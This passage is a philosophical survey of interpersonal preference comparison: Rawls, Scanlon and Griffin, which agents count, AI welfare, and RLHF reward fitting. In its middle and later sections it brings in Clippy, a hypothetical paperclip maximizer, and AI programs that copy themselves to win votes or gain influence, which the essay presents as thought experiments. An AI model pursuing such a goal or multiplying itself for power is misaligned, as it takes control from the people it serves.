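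To do that, he needs a rule connecting feelings with desires. Adam Pautz suggested that pleasant experiences give us reason to want things. Williams disagrees, because people often feel bad about honest criticism of their work even though they want it, and they should relax rather than want it less. His own rule is that feelings and desires ought to match. If your belief that something is the case comes with a good or bad feeling, you ought to have an equally strong intrinsic desire for or against it. An intrinsic desire is for something in itself, apart from what it leads to or indicates. A monarch, for instance, may be sad about a beloved general's death but glad about the victory it brought. The rule leaves open which should change when a feeling and a desire don't match. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering, for example, should stop enjoying it and has no reason to start wanting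 it.

There are two ways to interpret Bob*. We could attribute to him the moderate desires that would be reasonable for someone in his position, but then his feelings would be far too positive for his desires. Or we could attribute to him desires as positive as his feelings, which would fit those feelings but be less reasonable. Williams holds that an interpreter should look first for attitudes that fit together, and only then for attitudes that are reasonable. On that principle, Bob* really does want to go running more than Bob does.

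This denies premise 5a, since preferences now have a strength that their place in a ranking does not determine. The proposal also has an answer to Broome's point that we have no time to feel anything about most of our preferences. Williams counts a feeling as belonging to a belief if the person would have that feeling when attending to the belief. And feelings need not match every desire. A person's choices fix everything about their utilities except the zero and the unit, so two reliable matches would in principle be enough to fix those.

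Real people may not have two reliable matches between their desires and their feelings. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but feels at least as upset when someone jumps a queue. Suppose her choices show that she minds climate change a thousand times as much as queue-jumping, but both feel equally bad to her, at −5. If we match her desires to her feelings about queue-jumping, climate change gets −5,000, and if we match them to her feelings about climate change, queue-jumping gets −0.005. All her desires are a thousand times stronger on the first scale than on the second. Williams says that Sally is irrational because her feelings are out of line with her desires. That seems right, but it does not tell us which scale to use when we compare her with other people. He acknowledges that the case of Bob and Bob* is artificially simple and that most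 comparisons involve many more factors.

The proposal also assumes that feelings are comparable between people. Williams supposes that everyone's feelings belong to one space of possible feelings, much as everyone's colour experiences might belong to one space of colours. A sceptic like Jevons would deny that we could ever know this. Williams can fairly reply that he is explaining what makes comparisons true, not how we find out, and it is easier to believe in a hidden fact about how bad something feels than in a hidden fact about a ranking. But comparing desires then depends on comparing feelings, which hedonists have always needed to do. It also seems to follow that a placid person has weaker desires than an excitable person who makes all the same choices, so a utilitarian would give the placid person less weight in deciding what to put in a shared garden.

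An agent without feelings could still have preferences on this account. Under the rule, a feeling requires a matching desire, but a desire can occur without a feeling, so a committee that feels nothing cannot violate it. For the same reason, the rule doesn't help set a scale for the strength of the committee's desires. An interpreter could instead consider what strengths of desire would be reasonable for the committee, but that method failed to distinguish Bob from Bob*. Whatever standing such agents should have, anyone who doubts that there are reasonable strengths of desire would have to say that the committee's desires are neither stronger nor weaker than its members'.

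Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, looks to the brain for a basis for comparing how strongly different people want things. Vlaovic assumes the philosopher Tim Schroeder's theory of desire, on which desires are based in what neuroscientists call reward learning. Facts about this learning would then make it true that one person wants something more than another does. This would avoid having to compare feelings, but it would allow comparisons with a committee only if something in the committee learned from reward in the relevant way.

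## Basing comparison on shared goods instead of preferences

A housing officer with one empty flat and two applicants usually asks who is sleeping in a car, who has children and who is ill, rather than who wants the flat more. She learns from the answers what the applicants have and what they can do, and she can compare them without a common scale for the strength of desires. Some philosophers think comparisons between people should work like this, and some think they mostly do already.

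### Rawls and the bare person

John Rawls developed the best-known version of the idea in a theory of justice he offered as an alternative to utilitarianism. His essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams, discusses Kolm's remark that comparisons for purposes of justice require people's preferences to be identical in some respect. Kolm saw two ways to achieve this. One is to put everything that makes people differ into the object of their preferences, which is how he arrived at a fundamental preference. The other is to consider only a few things that everyone wants more of. Rawls rejects the first and adopts a form of the second.

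Broome objects that the argument for a fundamental preference fails. Rawls asks what people would be like if they had one. Suppose everybody used Arrow's function w = u(x, y) to rank all combinations of circumstances x and personal characteristics y. If Rob the banker ranked above Paul the artist, Paul would rather be Rob, complete with Rob's aims and character. Paul would also have reason to revise his own aims and attachments whenever this would move him up the ranking. Rawls calls such people "bare persons", who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and would abandon their loyalties for greater overall satisfaction. Rawls thinks this explains Arrow's unease that the method denies people's individuality.

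A defender of the shared ranking could reply that it might place lives of lasting commitment above lives of drifting, so Paul would be worse off if he gave up painting too easily. This makes the charge less serious, but Paul would then be sticking with painting because of where it put him in the ranking, while most painters would give a reason related to painting itself.

Rawls also believes that people could form a shared ranking only if they were hedonists, since hedonists judge every life by its pleasure. Otherwise he expects deadlock, and he illustrates this with a society in which half the people value the contemplation of nature, gentleness and the care of living things, while the other half value self-discipline, risk and competition. Each half finds the other's way of life distasteful, and they have no common basis for ranking everyone's situation. But they can still live under the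 same laws, and to do so they need a way to compare the claims people make on one another.

### Primary goods

Rawls's proposal is to compare people's shares of primary goods, which citizens need whatever else they want. There are five kinds:

- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and of association
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities
- the powers that go with positions of responsibility
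- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need to have a sense of their own worth

The difference from Arrow is easy to see in symbols. Rawls writes a person's index of primary goods as

g = f(xᵢ, p),

where xᵢ is the primary goods that person i has, and p describes a citizen as such, someone free and equal who can cooperate with others over a complete life. Arrow's y varied from person to person, but p is the same for everyone. Two people with the same goods therefore have the same index, however much their tastes and aims differ.

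Rawls bases the list on an ideal of the citizen as someone with two overriding interests, one in having and acting on a sense of justice, and the other in being able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. People need freedom of conscience to revise their conception of the good, and income is useful in pursuing almost any. Rawls does not rely on a survey of what people want, and he doubts that one would find many ends that everyone shares. A hermit who has no interest in money is therefore not a counterexample, because Rawls counts income among the things people need as citizens, which can differ from what they like.

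Arrow objected that equal incomes do not satisfy people equally. One person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls agrees, but he thinks adults have some part in forming their tastes. Those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to what they could expect to afford, and it would be unfair to give them less so that others needn't adjust theirs. This argument is convincing for expensive tastes but less so for John, the depressed man from Sevilla's example, who presumably did not cultivate his depression. If John has the same liberties and income as a happy man, the two have the same index. That would be a bad result for a theory of welfare, but Rawls says his index shows only what citizens can claim from their institutions and is not meant to measure psychological well-being.

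Everyone needs primary goods, so people have parallel wants, and these can conflict. Paul's freedom of conscience takes nothing away from Rob's. But if both want a larger share of a fixed sum of money, or the only headteacher post, they are in the position of Francis and Charles. Rawls relies on principles of justice, not the list of primary goods, to settle such conflicts. These principles secure equal liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second, and then allow only those inequalities that most benefit the worst off.

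### Reasons for wanting things

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argues that desires do not explain what is good for a person, even within a single life. Suppose that a man would badly want to learn French if he fully appreciated what it would add to his life. According to an informed-preference theory, learning French is good for him because it would satisfy that desire. Scanlon replies that the man's reason to learn it is the enjoyment and other benefits he would get from speaking it, and that his desire would be a response to those benefits and add nothing to them. If so, we can compare two people's lives by comparing the benefits in them, using their desires at most as a guide to finding those benefits.

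The theory still has to allow for the differences between people like Paul and Rob. Scanlon does this with the idea of a rational aim, one that a person actually has and has no good reason to give up. Success in such an aim makes that person's life better, so a good painting adds something to Paul's life that it would not add to Rob's. Scanlon also counts enjoyable experiences, and goods such as friendship and excellence in art or science. Friendship and excellence depend on a person's aims but consist of more than success in them. A misanthrope whose neighbours are devoted to him may get plenty of help from them, but he misses what is good about friendship itself because he doesn't care about them.

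The philosopher James Griffin, in *Contra el modelo del gusto* ("Against the Taste Model"), attacks the view that things become valuable to us because we desire them. He admits that this view fits a preference for pears over apples quite well, but he describes two cases it fits less well. In the first, a man always wants to be the centre of attention. Fifteen years of psychoanalysis have taught him all the relevant facts, including how much he offends people, and he still wants it. It is hard to believe that getting his way improves his life, except by sparing him frustration. In the second, someone wants to walk home without stepping on a line in the pavement. Doing so might be fun or relieve boredom, and anyone can see the value of fun, but the wish itself adds no further value. Griffin concludes that to see something as good for a person, we have to see it as an instance of something good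 for any normal human being.

Griffin's main example is accomplishment, meaning doing something that gives one's life weight or point. Difficulty isn't enough, so swallowing more goldfish than anyone else doesn't count. A few people might be so anxious about their ambitions that they would do better to give them up. Griffin treats this as a conflict between two values, and he thinks that anyone who sees no value at all in accomplishment has failed to understand what it is.

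Griffin then considers a judge comparing Socrates, who struggles to understand things and often fails, with a fool who enjoys each day as it comes. If she asks which life she prefers, her own tastes will decide the matter, as they did for the academic and the financial adviser. A fair judge has to set her tastes aside, but then she has no basis for preferring either life. Measuring the two men's desires would not help her much either. Someone brought up to be discreet may say only that she wouldn't mind the last piece of cake while somebody else clamours for it, which tells us little about who would benefit more. Griffin thinks the judge can make progress only if she has some idea of what is worth having in a life.

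A preference theorist might accept that a good must be intelligible to others but deny that it must also be good for them. Rob can understand why painting is good for Paul without thinking it would be good for himself. Griffin would reply that painting is good for Paul as accomplishment or enjoyment, and that these are good for Rob too. Griffin has a harder time explaining where his whole list of shared goods comes from. He agrees with Davidson that we could not understand people without sharing some basic values with them, but he thinks these values are too few to support every comparison. For example, we can talk to Socrates without agreeing with him about whether he gains from understanding his place in the universe.

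### Writing the list and weighing the items

Someone has to draw up any list of shared goods, and people may reject what is on it. Griffin suspects that economists rely on actual preferences partly to avoid paternalism. He warns against confusing respect for a person's autonomy with concern for the quality of that person's life. We can believe that someone has made a bad choice and still think that it was theirs to make. A person's indifference to an item also doesn't always count against it. Sen and Williams point out that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. It would be perverse to conclude that freedom is worth less to that person. But any list can be defended by explaining away every objection like this, so the explanation has to be plausible in the particular case. Fear plausibly explains why a prisoner has stopped wanting to vote,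 but not why a contented hermit doesn't want a pension.

Even if people agreed on which goods to count, they could still disagree about how much weight to give each one. Suppose a nurse earns 30 and has 6 units of authority at work, while an accountant earns 50 and has 2. If a unit of authority counts for as much as 4 units of income, the nurse's total is 54 and the accountant's is 58. If it counts for as much as 6, the totals are 66 and 62, and the nurse is ahead. The sums for Ann and Bob's garden had a similar problem, but now we need an exchange rate between goods instead of between people. That is some progress, because one set of weights is enough to compare everybody, and people can argue about it in public.

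Rawls only partly explains how to weigh shared goods against one another. His principles give the basic liberties priority over everything else, but in the essay he mostly keeps to the simplest case, where only income and wealth are left to compare, and puts off the general problem of an index. Harsanyi objected even to the priorities. According to Fleurbaey and colleagues, he thought people acting together normally accept some finite trade-off between such goods, though he was willing to give moral duties absolute precedence over other interests. Scanlon doubts that general weights exist. He thinks how much enjoyment matters compared with success depends on the person's particular goals and circumstances.

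Charles Taylor goes further in "The Diversity of Goods", another essay in Sen and Williams. He argues that we regard some ways of living as higher than others, not just as containing more of the same goods. His examples include personal integrity and the Christian charity of Mother Teresa. We don't criticise people for not trying to get rich if they have no interest in it, but a sincere lack of interest in integrity doesn't excuse them from it. Taylor remarks that comforting the dying may not have been the most useful thing anyone could do in Calcutta, but that from another point of view the extremity of their situation makes calculation irrelevant. He thinks these goods have no common measure, and that theories which use a single standard look rigorous only because they leave out whatever they cannot calculate.

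Taylor makes this criticism of contract theories of justice as well as of utilitarianism, so it applies to Rawls. For instance, many people value living in a republic whose citizens decide their future together, and would value it even if an enlightened despot could make them richer. An index of each citizen's liberties and income does not obviously include this good. Taylor admits, though, that people have only one life in which to answer all these demands, so they have to rank them. Governments with limited budgets also have to set priorities. If Taylor is right, they will have to do so without a formula, and two reasonable governments may set different priorities.

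### The man with the monument

In 1975 Scanlon gave an example of someone who would gladly trade a good on most people's lists for one that is on hardly anybody's. The man would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. Call him Ivo, and suppose that he has £40 a week left after rent, which is exactly what a decent diet costs. He spends £15 on food and £25 on stone. His neighbour Dina has only £15 left after rent and spends all of it on food. They eat equally badly, but whether they are equally badly off depends on the measure:

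| What we compare | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | Ivo has what he most wants out of what he can afford, and so does Dina; we need a common scale to say more |
| Diet | They are equally badly off |
| Income, as a primary good | Ivo is better off by £25 |
| Ability to eat well | Ivo is better off, because he could eat well if he chose |

The last row is the sort of comparison Amartya Sen favours. He compares people's capability sets, the things they are able to do or be, such as being healthy or taking part in social life. In this case capabilities and income give the same result. But suppose Ivo fell ill and needed a special diet costing £80. His income would be the same, but he could no longer eat well. Rawls avoids such cases by assuming that everyone's physical and mental capacities are within a normal range. He suggests in a footnote that Sen's measure may prove an "essential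 complement" to his own when we drop that assumption. Sen's measure has the same drawbacks as any other list, since somebody has to decide which abilities matter and how much.

Suppose that a charity has £25 to give away, and that Ivo, still healthy, wants more stone even more than Dina wants more food. Most people would agree that Dina should get the money, but it is less clear what justifies this. Scanlon held that a stranger's claim on us depends on what the interest is, and need not be proportional to how much it matters to the stranger. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, says that we appear to use objective criteria in such cases, but that the reasons for doing so "seem inconclusive and possibly circular." Saying that Dina's claim is stronger because food is more urgent than monuments only restates the criterion. Scanlon considers the possibility that people construct a standard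 of urgency for moral argument because it is the best one they can all accept when their preferences differ. Rawls thinks his own index is close to this. Dina has an obvious reason to accept such a standard, and Ivo has a weaker one, though he too might be glad of it if he lost his income.

Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, finds the argument "very wrong" in the debate over whether to give people cash or goods. The example does raise a difficulty there. If Ivo had only £15 too, his claim to food would be as strong as Dina's. If the charity gave each of them £25, Dina would eat properly and Ivo would buy stone. If it gave them food instead, Ivo would eat properly but get something he valued less than the money. We can use a list of shared goods to decide who should get help and still let them decide how to use it. That would suit Rawls, who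 wants society to provide all-purpose means and individuals to take responsibility for their ends.

Whether Ivo is making his own life worse is a separate question, because Scanlon distinguishes the measures we use for moral claims from any account of how well a life is going for the person living it. Two people could have equal primary goods or equal capabilities even if one was much happier and more successful. So Ivo's monument might make his life go better without strengthening his claim on the charity. On Scanlon's account, the monument makes his life go better if the aim is worthwhile, but Ivo and an unbelieving neighbour disagree about whether honouring this god is worthwhile.

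### Preferences as evidence

We could also keep using preferences, but only as evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson do. They offer this view as a partial defence of welfare economics, because it lets economists rely on willingness to pay without any philosophical theory of well-being. The evidence is good only when people seek their own benefit and judge it well. Someone buying shoes probably meets both conditions, but Ivo may not. If he builds the monument for the sake of his god, his willingness to pay for stone isn't evidence about his own welfare.

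Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks this defence is incomplete because Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best we have. Fumagalli's point that this is hard to establish without some theory of welfare applies here too, so anyone who uses preferences as evidence will probably need at least a rough list of goods as well.

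Even perfectly reliable evidence of this kind would be about one person at a time, so it would not show whether Dina gains more from bread than Rob does from a bus ticket. Preferences could be more useful for weighing the items on a list. If nearly all well-informed people would give up a tenth of their income for safer work, that is some evidence of how much safety matters to a life. But Voorhoeve wants a public standard to reflect the importance people give to things, and because their trade-offs vary, any single set of weights will misstate that importance for some of them. If we let everyone use their own weights, we again have separate rankings that we cannot compare.

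### How abstract a list can be

People who propose lists of shared goods can accept that having preferences does not show that agents share any values. They claim that people share goods or needs for some other reason, such as their role as citizens or the kind of creatures they are. This answers the objection only if the items on the list have enough content, and it is tempting to remove content to get agreement. Unbelievers will reject "honouring God", but they may accept "living by one's deepest convictions", and almost anyone will accept "having what is worth having". That last item is as empty as "a good life", which fits every agent's preferences.

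Many items have more content than that. "Accomplishment" passes the test applied to the two hedonists, because an agent could have preferences that don't fit the description. Someone who wanted only to drift pleasantly through life, or to swallow goldfish, would not be pursuing accomplishment in Griffin's sense. So if Paul and Rob both want accomplishment, they share a value, though they want it in the parallel way, each for himself. The hermit's indifference to money likewise shows that "income" has content.

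The content may still be too thin for the comparisons we want to make. Suppose Paul has painted three good pictures and Rob has rescued a failing bank. Both have accomplished something, but to say who has accomplished more we would have to compare painting with banking, which is what they disagreed about. A more specific list would help, such as one that counted pictures sold or jobs saved, but Paul or Rob could reasonably object to it. Income is specific and easy to measure, and the two men can probably agree that they need it. Rob is better off by that measure, and Paul can accept this as a reason to tax Rob more heavily without believing that Rob has the better life.

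## Which agents' preferences should count

Paul and Rob disagree about how to live, but nobody doubts that both of them count. It is less clear whether a collective should also consider what an insect, a company or a computer program prefers. A preference theorist can seemingly answer that it should include whatever has preferences, but how many things that covers depends on what a preference is.

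### From thermostats to people

This section considers five candidates. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than 22.5°C. An insect flies to the sweeter of two flowers. A company closes one factory and keeps another. An adult takes a job. The last is Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and plans intelligently to get them.

A preference can be a disposition to choose, an overall judgement of which option is better, or, in the thick sense, that judgement together with the reasons and evaluative descriptions behind it.

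| | Disposition to choose | Overall judgement | Judgement with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only on a loose definition | No | No |
| Insect | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes, if its board's decisions are its own | Perhaps, through the people in it |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clippy | Yes | Yes | Only about means |

The thermostat qualifies as a chooser only if a chooser need not know its options. Clippy can explain why it bought steel, but it can give no reason for valuing paperclips themselves, and it need not find them useful or elegant.

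A less demanding concept of preference applies to more things but tells us less about them. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, even a thermostat might have one. If it requires ranking options for reasons, anything with preferences must have concepts such as comfort or fairness, and Davidson would add that it shares many of its values with us. Newborn babies don't meet that standard, but hardly anyone would leave them out. The table also doesn't show which candidates can feel. Whether they can judge may not settle this, since an insect might feel pain without judging anything and Clippy might judge well but feel nothing.

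*Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik 2006) discusses both consciousness and agency as possible grounds for counting something's preferences. Tomasik is willing to give a thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight, since people and animals are in some ways very complicated thermostats. But he would probably rather frustrate ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. He thinks a preference utilitarian would have to care to some degree about conscious aliens whose overriding goal was to compute digits of pi.

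Companies and nation states also pursue goals, which may differ from what any of their members consciously want. Tomasik is reluctant to count them separately from their members, partly because that seems to count the same people twice. He is more inclined to care about aliens that have goals but no consciousness, and he suspects this is because he can imagine being an alien more easily than being a corporation. That may well explain his intuition, but it is a weak reason to count such aliens and not corporations.

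### Being good to Clippy

Suppose we want to treat Clippy well. We could draw up a table with a row for each agent, a column for each possible future, and a number in every cell. The numbers might measure how strongly each agent would favour each future if well informed, or how good each future would be for that agent. These measures can differ. For example, Ivo, who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, might want someone to finish it after his death, but it isn't obvious that its completion would be good for him.

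The difference between what an agent wants and what is good for it is greater with Clippy. Clippy doesn't want paperclips for its own benefit, and it would let us melt it down if the metal would make enough of them. We can easily fill in its row in the table of what agents want, but we hardly know what to write in the table of what is good for them, because Clippy has no interest in health, friendship or pleasure and may have no idea of its own good.

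This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to be good to agents with alien aims. One option is to decide what is good for them by some standard other than their whole ranking, such as pleasure. We will then sometimes do things they would rather we hadn't, even if they were fully informed and wished no harm to anyone. For example, we might send Ivo on holiday when he wanted stone. This is most awkward for people who believe that things are valuable only in relation to somebody's attitudes. They cannot say that Ivo is mistaken about his good, so they are just giving him what they themselves want him to have.

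The other option is to give agents whatever they want. Ivo gets his stone, but if there are enough Clippys in distant galaxies, we should also stop saving lives and make paperclips, even though the Clippys will never find out. This option also has odd results for creating agents. If we could make more paperclips out of a heap of metal than Clippy would ever make, Clippy would prefer not to be built.

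A compromise is to give agents only things they want, but to choose among those things by our own standards. We would give Ivo bread, which he wants, even though he would prefer stone. This policy seems more defensible, but it relies on our own values and does little for agents who want nothing we consider worth having. We might make Clippy a few paperclips out of courtesy, but we would not sacrifice something important, such as a hospital, to make them.

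### Four rules for a collective

The most inclusive rule is to count everything that chooses. Suppose a family of four wants the windows open on a cold day, and their house has five thermostats set to 22.5°C. If each of the nine gets 1 for its preferred option and 0 for the other, the windows stay shut by five to four. The rule is purely preference-based, since it requires no view about what is worth wanting. It does require a view about where one chooser ends and another begins, because a company contains people and a brain contains subsystems that push for different actions. Giving thermostats less weight because they are simple would avoid the five-to-four result, but it would treat complexity as important in its own right.

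A collective could instead count only agents that can feel. This excludes the thermostats and probably the company, and includes insects if they can feel. Preferences still determine how well each agent is doing, since the rule doesn't restrict what agents may want, but they no longer determine who counts. If two Clippys had the same ranking and only one could feel, only that one would count.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, make this rule look strange by imagining an AI system that reasons and acts as a person does but feels nothing, until an upgrade gives it about as much feeling as a shrimp. They find it wildly disproportionate that so small a change could turn something with the moral standing of a chair into a full member of society. The same upgrade would add all of Clippy's preferences about paperclips to the sum, even if its new feelings had nothing to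 do with paperclips. We could count only preferences that involve feeling, but that would exclude Broome's preference for an extra £50 of salary and bring the theory much closer to hedonism.

Another option is to count only self-regarding preferences. Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. This rule counts her wish to read it but not his wish to stop her. The rule also protects generous people. If Mira cares as much about Tom as about herself, and Tom cares only about himself, counting all their preferences gives Tom's needs the support of two people and Mira's the support of one.

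The drawback of counting only self-regarding preferences is that it can override what everyone involved wants. Suppose a charity can give a mother and her daughter 5 units of benefit each, on some common scale, or give the daughter 9 and the mother nothing. The mother cares far more about her daughter than about herself, so both want the daughter to have the 9. Under this rule, the charity should still choose the equal split, because it gives a total of 10 rather than 9. Clippy hardly counts under the rule, since almost nothing it wants is about itself.

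Sen and Williams say that valuing personal preferences above preferences about other people means rejecting welfarism, the view that we should judge states of affairs only by welfare or by people getting what they prefer. That is true if a person's welfare includes getting everything they prefer. Someone who thinks that only preferences about oneself affect welfare can value personal preferences above others and still be a preference theorist, but must explain which preferences are about oneself.

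Harsanyi's rule excludes hostile preferences. In his essay in Sen and Williams, he argues that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality." Harsanyi also accepts a principle of preference autonomy, on which a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. So he can admit that satisfying a sadistic preference is good for the sadist and still leave that good out of the total. On this reading, he combines a preference theory of welfare with a moral view about whose satisfactions a collective should promote.

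We cannot apply his rule by looking at rankings alone. Suppose a thousand people want a stranger to suffer in a place they will never see, and the stranger does not want to suffer. In another case, a thousand people want a road through a valley they will never visit, and one resident wants the valley left alone. The numbers in the two cases could be identical, so we have to know what the preferences are about, and often why people hold them. Someone who wants a colleague to lose a bonus may be envious, or may think that the colleague cheated. The rule therefore needs a thick concept of preference and a theory of which motives are hostile.

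Harsanyi admits that he lacks such a theory. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but Harsanyi says Nelson gave no clear formal criterion. Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion. Clippy has none of the hostile motives Harsanyi lists. It would take the steel out of a hospital without any ill will towards the patients, so its preference for paperclips would still count in the total.

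### Whether AI systems qualify

Philosophers have recently begun asking these questions about real AI systems. One experiment in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared language models' stated preferences with their choices as they moved around a virtual environment. The two generally correlated well. This is good evidence that the models have preferences in the sense of stable dispositions to choose, but it doesn't show that satisfying those preferences would be good for them.

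*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, might have well-being. Some of them store what they have observed and what they want as English sentences in text files, and these sentences help cause their actions. On most philosophical theories, a state with that kind of content and effect is a desire, whether or not the agent is conscious. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, such agents could have it.

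On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so an agent without experiences would have no desires. The philosopher Chris Heathwood holds that only desires involving genuine attraction contribute to well-being. This excludes the desires of a man who feels compelled to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about it. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. That test also excludes the man with the radios, but it seems to leave out what Heathwood meant by finding something appealing. It would also mean that Clippy was genuinely attracted to making paperclips.

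Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, set a more demanding standard. They look for a system that treats certain memories, beliefs and goals as its own and uses them together to guide what it does. To find out whether a goal belongs to the agent or only to its designer, they propose testing whether the agent keeps to it without being told to, even when it loses something by doing so, and revises it when given good reasons. Their standard is close to the thick concept of preference. They accept that feeling may be necessary for welfare, but since nobody can rule out desire-based theories, they recommend precautions in proportion to the evidence.

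Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base their standard on the two capacities of Rawls's citizen, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, rather than on preferences. They argue that a system could have both capacities without feeling anything, and would then be owed the respect due to a person. They do not think that any current system has these capacities. Clippy would not meet the standard, however sophisticated its plans were, because it lacks a sense of justice.

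*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is also sceptical about current systems, holding that they matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. The case for including future systems could be much stronger. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who has no say in the laws and economic arrangements she has to live under. The paper concludes that leaving her out plausibly wrongs her. That is hard to deny if Emma is like an adult in the relevant ways, but it doesn't follow that a thermostat or Clippy should have a say.

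### Monsters and cheap tastes

Once a collective has decided whom to include, it must decide how much weight to give each of them. Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them. A hedonist can make sense of such beings, since a being might feel pleasures far more intense than ours.

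It is unclear what a preference theorist could mean by saying that one agent wants something more than another does. If we multiply all the utilities of Clippy, a paperclip maximizer, by a million, they still describe the same choices, including choices between gambles. In an example from Tomasik, Chris wants to build domino towers, Dorothy wants there to be none, and Dorothy should get her way because her preference is twice as strong. But if their rankings are all we have, "twice as strong" has no meaning. So without a common scale, a preference theorist can't tell us whether a utility monster wants things more than we do.

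We could give every agent equal weight by normalising their utilities. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. Tomasik imagines an agent whose life can go only two ways, with 62 cookies or with 63. If each agent's utilities are scaled from worst to best, the extra cookie counts as much for this agent as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of torture does for somebody else. He prefers to weight preferences by their intensity, but if intensity comes from feelings, an unfeeling agent's preferences may have none.

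Shulman and Bostrom also consider weights based on what each party could get by bargaining. A utility monster would then receive no more than its bargaining power allowed. But they think this approach comes perilously close to "might makes right", and it gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak.

Equal weights don't get rid of the utility monster either, because an agent can have preferences that take very few resources to satisfy. Suppose a thousand programs each want only that a red button be pressed at least once. One press takes all of them from 0 to 1, for a total gain of 1,000, while feeding a hungry person might take that person from 0.4 to 0.5. Some philosophers would exclude such pointless preferences, which is another restriction on content. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would help much, since designers could give digital minds a desire for knowledge, love and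 achievement and use few resources to satisfy it in virtual reality.

If satisfied preferences are good in themselves, we could improve the world by giving everyone the additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4. Tomasik contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who holds that we ought to satisfy existing preferences but have no obligation to create new satisfied ones. On Fehige's view, there is no reason to build the thousand programs, but once somebody has built them, we still have to decide how much they count.

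### Counting copies

Even without any new kinds of agent, the result of a count depends on who is included. Tomasik, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, points out that his dispute with people who value wilderness looks fairly even until we count the animals' preferences not to be eaten alive, which would far outweigh everyone else's. The other side may object that he included the animals because they support his position. Asking what we would choose if we might turn out to be any agent at random doesn't settle the matter, because we would first have to decide whether we were equally likely to be any agent or more likely to be one with a bigger brain.

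Programs raise a problem that existing animals don't, because a program can add to its own side by copying itself. In the earlier example, Ann's utilities were 1 for apple trees and 0.3 for a barbecue, and Bob's were 0 and 1, so the barbecue won by 1.3 to 1. If Ann were a program and copied herself once, the apple trees would win by 2 to 1.6, although nobody's tastes had changed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if every running copy of an AI system had a vote, the systems that multiplied fastest would end up with most of the power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that such systems might merge as well as split, so it may be unclear how many persons there are to give votes to.

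One remedy is to make Ann and her copy share a single vote. This removes the incentive to copy, but it becomes unfair if the copies later lead separate lives. After enough rounds of copying, somebody with a distinct character and plans might have a thousandth of a vote because of a decision made before she existed.

Yoshizawa and Kanai suggest counting contents instead of copies. If two systems have the same memories, goals and commitments, they have the same interests, and on a desire-based theory those interests do not grow in proportion to the number of copies. As the systems diverge through different experiences, deleting one becomes a greater potential loss. They note that none of this follows if welfare depends on experience, since each copy might have its own experiences.

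They also note that an agent may be committed to the survival of its own particular copy. If Ann and her copy each want to be the one that keeps running, and only one computer is available, they are in the same position as Francis and Charles. Treating their preferences as a single interest would hide the conflict. Programs could also still gain influence by copying themselves. If copies count for more as they become less alike, a program that wants more influence has a reason to give its copies different experiences while making sure they all keep voting for apple trees.

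## Whose values an AI system should serve

Philosophers have not agreed on who counts, but developers already train language models on people's preferences, mostly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use this technique. RLHF combines many people's choices into one set of scores, so anyone who uses it compares one person's preferences with another's, whether or not they mean to.

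### From comparisons to a reward

First, human annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. The developer then uses these choices to fit a reward r, which assigns a number to each answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it tends to give high-reward answers, while keeping it fairly close to the original.

To fit the reward, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that someone chooses answer a over answer b is

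P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If annotators choose each of two responses half the time, the two rewards are equal. If they choose one response 75% of the time, its reward is higher by 1.1, and if they choose it 99% of the time, by 4.6. Adding 5 to every reward would change none of these probabilities, so the zero is arbitrary, as it was for Ann and Bob. The unit is fixed, because a difference of 1.1 always means that annotators choose the response with the higher reward three times as often as the other.

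The method's common unit comes from the noise in the annotators' choices, although nobody asked them how much anything mattered to them. Suppose that Emily mildly prefers a short answer, A, to a longer one, B, and picks it 99% of the time because she knows what she likes. Faruk has the illness the question is about, and B would help him much more than A, but he finds medical writing hard to judge and picks B only 60% of the time. If they make the same number of comparisons, A wins 69.5% of them, and the method gives it a reward 0.8 higher than B's. Emily's choices count for more than Faruk's because they are more consistent, even though she has much less at stake.

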